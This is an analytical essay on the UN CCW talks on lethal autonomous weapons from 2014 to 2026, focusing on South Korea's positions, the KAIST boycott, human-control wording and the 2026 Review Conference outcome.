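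Delegates discussed questions that the boycott had raised. Walsh had doubted that anyone could control an unmanned submarine that was out of contact. According to Gill's summary, such a weapon was raised as an example of how autonomy could improve compliance with the laws of war. The autonomous underwater vessel would carry torpedoes and use sonar and a ship registry to tell civilian ships from military ones. Delegates also insisted that a weapon keep a communication link with its commanders, even an intermittent one.

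Delegations also raised the Martens Clause independently of the KAIST episode. Pytlak lists the African Group, Panama, Mexico and Greece as referring to it on Monday, and the African Group spoke before Human Rights Watch did.

### The results of the session

Wareham counted 84 states at the session. Davey gives 82, as does Ortiz in *Diplomats Debate Future of 'Killer Robots'*, a short report for the Arms Control Association. The states took no formal decisions, as expected. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it yet. On Friday delegates discussed a treaty, a political declaration and better use of existing law without choosing between them. Human Rights Watch did not get the mandate it wanted for November. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session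 of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), adopted in August, recommended only another ten days of meetings in 2019.

The Campaign's list of states calling for a ban grew from 22 to 26. Austria joined on Monday, and China, Colombia and Djibouti on Friday. China was the most surprising addition, but when campaigners asked, it confirmed that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, as Wareham (2018) acknowledged in her closing statement. States could still develop and produce them. China also defined these weapons very narrowly. By Pytlak's account, they had to be totally autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them little.

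Agreement on human control was wider. On Wednesday Docherty told delegates on behalf of Human Rights Watch that "virtually all states" wanted people to keep control over the use of force (*Statement on Meaningful Human Control*, 2018). Gill drew a similar conclusion, but the terms he listed show how loose the agreement was. States could choose "control", "judgment", "supervision" or "involvement", and describe it as "meaningful", "appropriate" or "sufficient".

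Davey writes that countries met "in the wake of this growing pressure" from the boycott and the Google protest. The meeting did come after both, but that does not show that the pressure changed anyone's position. None of the summaries mentions any of the four new supporters of a ban citing KAIST, and four is about as many as one would expect without a boycott. Going by the dates on Wareham's list, four states joined the call for a ban at the CCW meeting of May 2014, two in April 2015, five in April 2016, five that December and three in November 2017.

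Some of the changes have other possible explanations. African states had held a seminar in Geneva on 27 March, a week before the boycott, to consider a common approach, and on 9 April the African Group called for a binding instrument and a ban on weapons outside human control. Djibouti, an African state, joined the list four days later. China had told the CCW in 2016 that it saw a need for a new instrument. The agreement on human control goes back further. Human Rights Watch later found strong interest or convergence on it at every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019. No comparable explanation is on record for Austria or Colombia, but no evidence links their decisions to KAIST either.

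## South Korea's position in the talks, 2014 to 2026

In April 2015, three years before the boycott, South Korea told the CCW's second meeting on autonomous weapons that it was "wary" of fully autonomous weapons that would operate without "meaningful human control", because they might malfunction, there might be nobody to hold accountable for what they did, and they raised ethical concerns. Mary Wareham quoted this passage in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' March 2018 letter asking the foreign minister about KAIST.

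The statement used the campaigners' own phrase and reasons, which made it very sympathetic to their cause. But South Korea did not ask for a ban, and being wary of the weapons did not rule out developing them. In the same statement, it said it was determined to promote peaceful uses of robots. It had also spoken of robots that would protect soldiers from serious risks, for example by removing improvised bombs. By November 2017, Wareham counted South Korea among six states that opposed any action at that stage.

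### The change of wording in April 2018

South Korea spoke on the first day of the April 2018 session. According to Pytlak, it urged delegates to consider whether the interaction between people and machines was appropriate, rather than the scope of human control. Like India, it also mentioned what the technology could contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Several states insisted that day that the talks should not restrict civilian uses of AI, which reminded Pytlak of the arguments over "peaceful uses" in nuclear diplomacy.

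The difference in wording matters because the two questions lead to different kinds of rule. A rule on the scope of human control would specify which decisions a person must make. If those include the decision to fire at a particular target, a weapon that makes this decision itself breaks the rule. A rule requiring appropriate interaction would cover how people and the machine work together, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon, the place and the enemy. A government could then argue that it is appropriate for an officer to set the area, the hours and the type of target in advance and let the weapon do the rest. It could also count testing, training and the design of the controls as part of the human role.

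A reasonable argument for South Korea's approach is that a rule about scope alone might not catch the case of an operator who has two seconds to approve whatever appears on a screen. That operator formally controls every shot but contributes very little. Campaigners call for "meaningful" human control because they recognise this problem. The GGE's agenda also used the term "human-machine interaction", so South Korea had not invented it to evade the issue. Still, the word "appropriate" leaves more to each government's judgment than the 2015 wording did.

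This change supports only limited conclusions, since Pytlak paraphrased South Korea's point in a single sentence. She does not report that South Korea withdrew its earlier position, and the country may well have considered the two compatible.

The Campaign had asked South Korea to explain at this session how people could keep meaningful control over targets and attacks. The GGE set aside Wednesday for this subject. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists 27 governments among that day's speakers, but not South Korea. It did not speak again until Friday, near the end of the debate on what the CCW should do next. It appears never to have answered the Campaign's letter in public.

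### Why KAIST's promise did not bind the government

Four days before South Korea's speech, the president of KAIST, a state-run university, publicly promised that it would do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". This was the campaigners' standard, and South Korea's diplomats soon steered the talks away from it.

The two positions did not conflict in law. A declaration binds a state internationally only if it comes from someone with the authority to commit the state, such as its president, its foreign minister or a representative they have empowered. The head of a university, even a government-funded one, has no such authority. Sung-Chul Shin did not claim it, and his promise covered only KAIST's own conduct. A declaration must also show an intention to be bound. South Korea's 2015 statement expressed wariness of the weapons but did not promise to forgo them,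 so it did not commit the state either.

The promise also did not limit what South Korea could build. KAIST does research, but it does not decide what the armed forces buy. Hanwha and the Agency for Defense Development, the government's weapons laboratory, could both work on autonomous weapons without the university. The Campaign had understood this in March, when it asked the foreign minister for national legislation, which would have covered the laboratory, the companies and the university.

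### The August 2018 session

The GGE met again on 27–31 August, with 88 states present, to agree on recommendations for 2019. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. France and Germany still wanted a political declaration. By the campaigners' count, a majority of states favoured starting treaty negotiations in 2019.

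The group recommended neither. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) reported that Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States blocked anything beyond more discussion. These states argued that concrete action was "premature" and wanted the CCW to explore the possible "benefits" of autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* names the same five states as opponents of a treaty, a declaration or any other new measure.

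In April, Wareham had not listed South Korea among the governments that explicitly rejected negotiations. But given its position in November 2017, South Korea had hardly changed sides. The proposal had become more definite, so states that thought action premature now had to object.

Both August accounts come from campaigners and attribute the same arguments to all five states, so they do not show which arguments South Korea itself made. It was not the most active of the five. According to Reaching Critical Will's list, Russia spoke twelve times, the United States ten and South Korea four on Thursday and Friday, when delegates worked through the draft report. However, speaking often is a poor measure of influence, because under the consensus rule a single firm objection is enough to block agreement.

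Delegates also found themselves negotiating a set of principles that, by Acheson's account, few of them had expected to discuss. The talks ran past one o'clock on Saturday morning, and the delegates kept going by sharing snacks. The ten principles in the group's report were, in substance:

- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS.
- People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
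- States must ensure accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command.
- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon when they develop or acquire it.
- They should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapon.
- Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
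- States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law.
- Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human.
- Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue and balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

The principles had no legal force, and the group adopted them without prejudice to later discussions. South Korea could easily accept them because they protected civilian technology, which it had spoken up for in April, and kept the subject in the CCW. They do not include the phrase "meaningful human control" or the word "benefits". Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico had refused to accept "benefits", and the closest its supporters got was the principle about complying with the law.

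In 2019 the CCW's parties added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction. Under this principle, the interaction could take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, and its extent would depend partly on the operational context. South Korea had asked for something close to this in April 2018, although many other states had worked on the same idea.

### The border with North Korea

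South Korea has a military reason for caution about a ban. Its war with North Korea ended in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty, and large armies still face each other across the Demilitarized Zone. Sentries get tired, and a low birth rate is reducing the number of conscripts who can stand guard. North Korea is also not a party to the CCW, and a new protocol would not bind it without its consent. South Korea could therefore give up a type of weapon that North Korea remained free to use.

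Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot, for the border with North Korea in the 2000s, and Hanwha bought the company in 2015. The robot carries a machine gun and uses cameras and heat sensors to detect and track intruders. Accounts differ on whether it needs human approval to fire, and some describe an automatic mode.

The gun meets the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon when it is switched to a mode in which it fires by itself, but not when a soldier must approve each shot, because a person then makes the decision to attack. The hardware might be identical in both cases. A rule about the scope of control would make the automatic mode unlawful. Under a test of appropriateness, South Korea could defend that mode on the grounds that the gun guards a fenced strip of land that civilians rarely enter.

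The critics' best answer is that South Korea would give up little if human control were required. It could keep the cameras, sensors and gun as long as a soldier decided when to shoot. It would lose only the option of taking the soldier out of that decision, and the border is a bad place to do that. A malfunction, the first danger South Korea named in 2015, could draw return fire there. Some people who cross are defectors, and a machine would have to tell them apart from infiltrators.

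This answer is strong for a sentry post, where a person usually has time to look, but weaker for an artillery or missile attack on Seoul, which is within range of North Korean guns. Defences against incoming shells and rockets have to react faster than a person can approve each shot. But many supporters of regulation would allow such systems within limits, and a treaty could permit them on those terms.

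Acheson answered reluctant military powers in general differently, by pointing out that other governments had banned landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons without them. South Korea has not joined any of those treaties. The precedents show that a ban can be adopted despite South Korea's objections, but they give little reason to expect the country to sign one.

South Korea criticised Russia by name for its war against Ukraine in both of the working papers it submitted to the CCW in 2024 and 2025, but did not mention North Korea in either. The border with North Korea may influence South Korea's thinking in private, but its arguments in these papers are mainly about procedure.

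### The working papers and the UN resolutions

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a new mandate, to run until 2026. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls the wording "a carefully crafted formula", under which the group would formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so states could draft its contents without first agreeing on whether it would be legally binding.

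South Korea supported this work, calling the chair's draft text and his efforts to build consensus "highly valuable and constructive" in a paper for the parties' annual meeting (Republic of Korea, 2024). It also looked forward to further deliberations based on a text. Its position had changed since August 2018, when the campaigners reported that it opposed work on any new measure. This support did not amount to support for a treaty, because the mandate left that question open.

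South Korea was less enthusiastic about moving the subject to New York. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, for a resolution that arranged informal consultations there the following year. South Korea's paper referred delegates to an explanation of vote it had delivered jointly with other states. South Korea hoped the consultations would help the GGE fulfil its mandate, so it wanted them to support the Geneva talks rather than replace them.

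A year later the CCW's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. South Korea put its views in writing, asking states to concentrate on the mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion" (Republic of Korea, 2025). It did not explain whose conclusion it meant, but it probably did not want the majority to settle on a treaty before the military powers had agreed to one. It again called the GGE the most appropriate forum and cited another joint explanation of its position in New York. Neither paper records how South Korea voted there.

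South Korea has meanwhile promoted its own UN resolution on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security, which Kim (2025) introduced in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), published on the government website Korea.net, reports that the UN has adopted this joint initiative with the Netherlands three years in a row and describes it as the UN's only resolution on military AI. That description is correct only if autonomous weapons are a separate subject, which is how South Korea treats them. It has led on the broader topic while leaving binding rules on autonomous weapons to a forum in which every party has a veto.

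### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE finished its work in the first week of September 2026 with a report that all its members accepted. The report characterises LAWS and requires "control and human judgment" so that their use complies with the law. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute, and Brazil regretted that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been removed. The parties had to decide at their Review Conference in November whether to begin negotiations.

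At the preparatory meeting for that conference the following week, South Korea's ambassador called the agreed elements "a remarkable milestone", according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). He also supported the full participation of observers, including campaigners, on the same day that Russia sought to restrict what they could say.

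The next day's discussion was about the future mandate. A second United Nations transcript, also titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records that South Korea asked for the work to stay in the CCW and include "all major states", and for governments to avoid splitting their efforts among several forums. South Korea expected the parties to find a mutually acceptable arrangement for "future discussions".

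Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines asked that week for a mandate to negotiate, and Brazil said that merely continuing the talks would be unacceptable. South Korea neither asked for negotiations nor rejected them. Its statement was closest to that of Japan, which also stressed the presence of the major powers and the need for rules that everyone could accept. This argument has some merit, since a treaty without the states that build these weapons would restrain few of the weapons. But a state can hold this view and still support negotiations, as South Africa did when it also warned against fragmentation but wanted a negotiating mandate.

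In October the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. Løvold's (2026) *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* reported that 163 countries voted for the latest General Assembly resolution on 29 October. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

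The conference opened on 16 November and overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened in the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets to show they were still in dispute. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain, and during the night an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning states were still considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three both had gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

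The work will continue to 2028, but the parties have not decided whether its result will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Løvold blamed the same two countries and did not mention South Korea.

This differs from August 2018, when campaigners named South Korea among the states that had blocked progress. It does not show that South Korea had joined the majority, because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors and a state can leave others to raise an objection it shares. The outcome met two of the requests South Korea had made in September, that the work stay in the CCW and that the major powers remain in it. South Korea could have accepted that result whether or not it had wanted a treaty. Its third request, that governments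 avoid fragmenting their efforts, may go unmet, because Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to act elsewhere.
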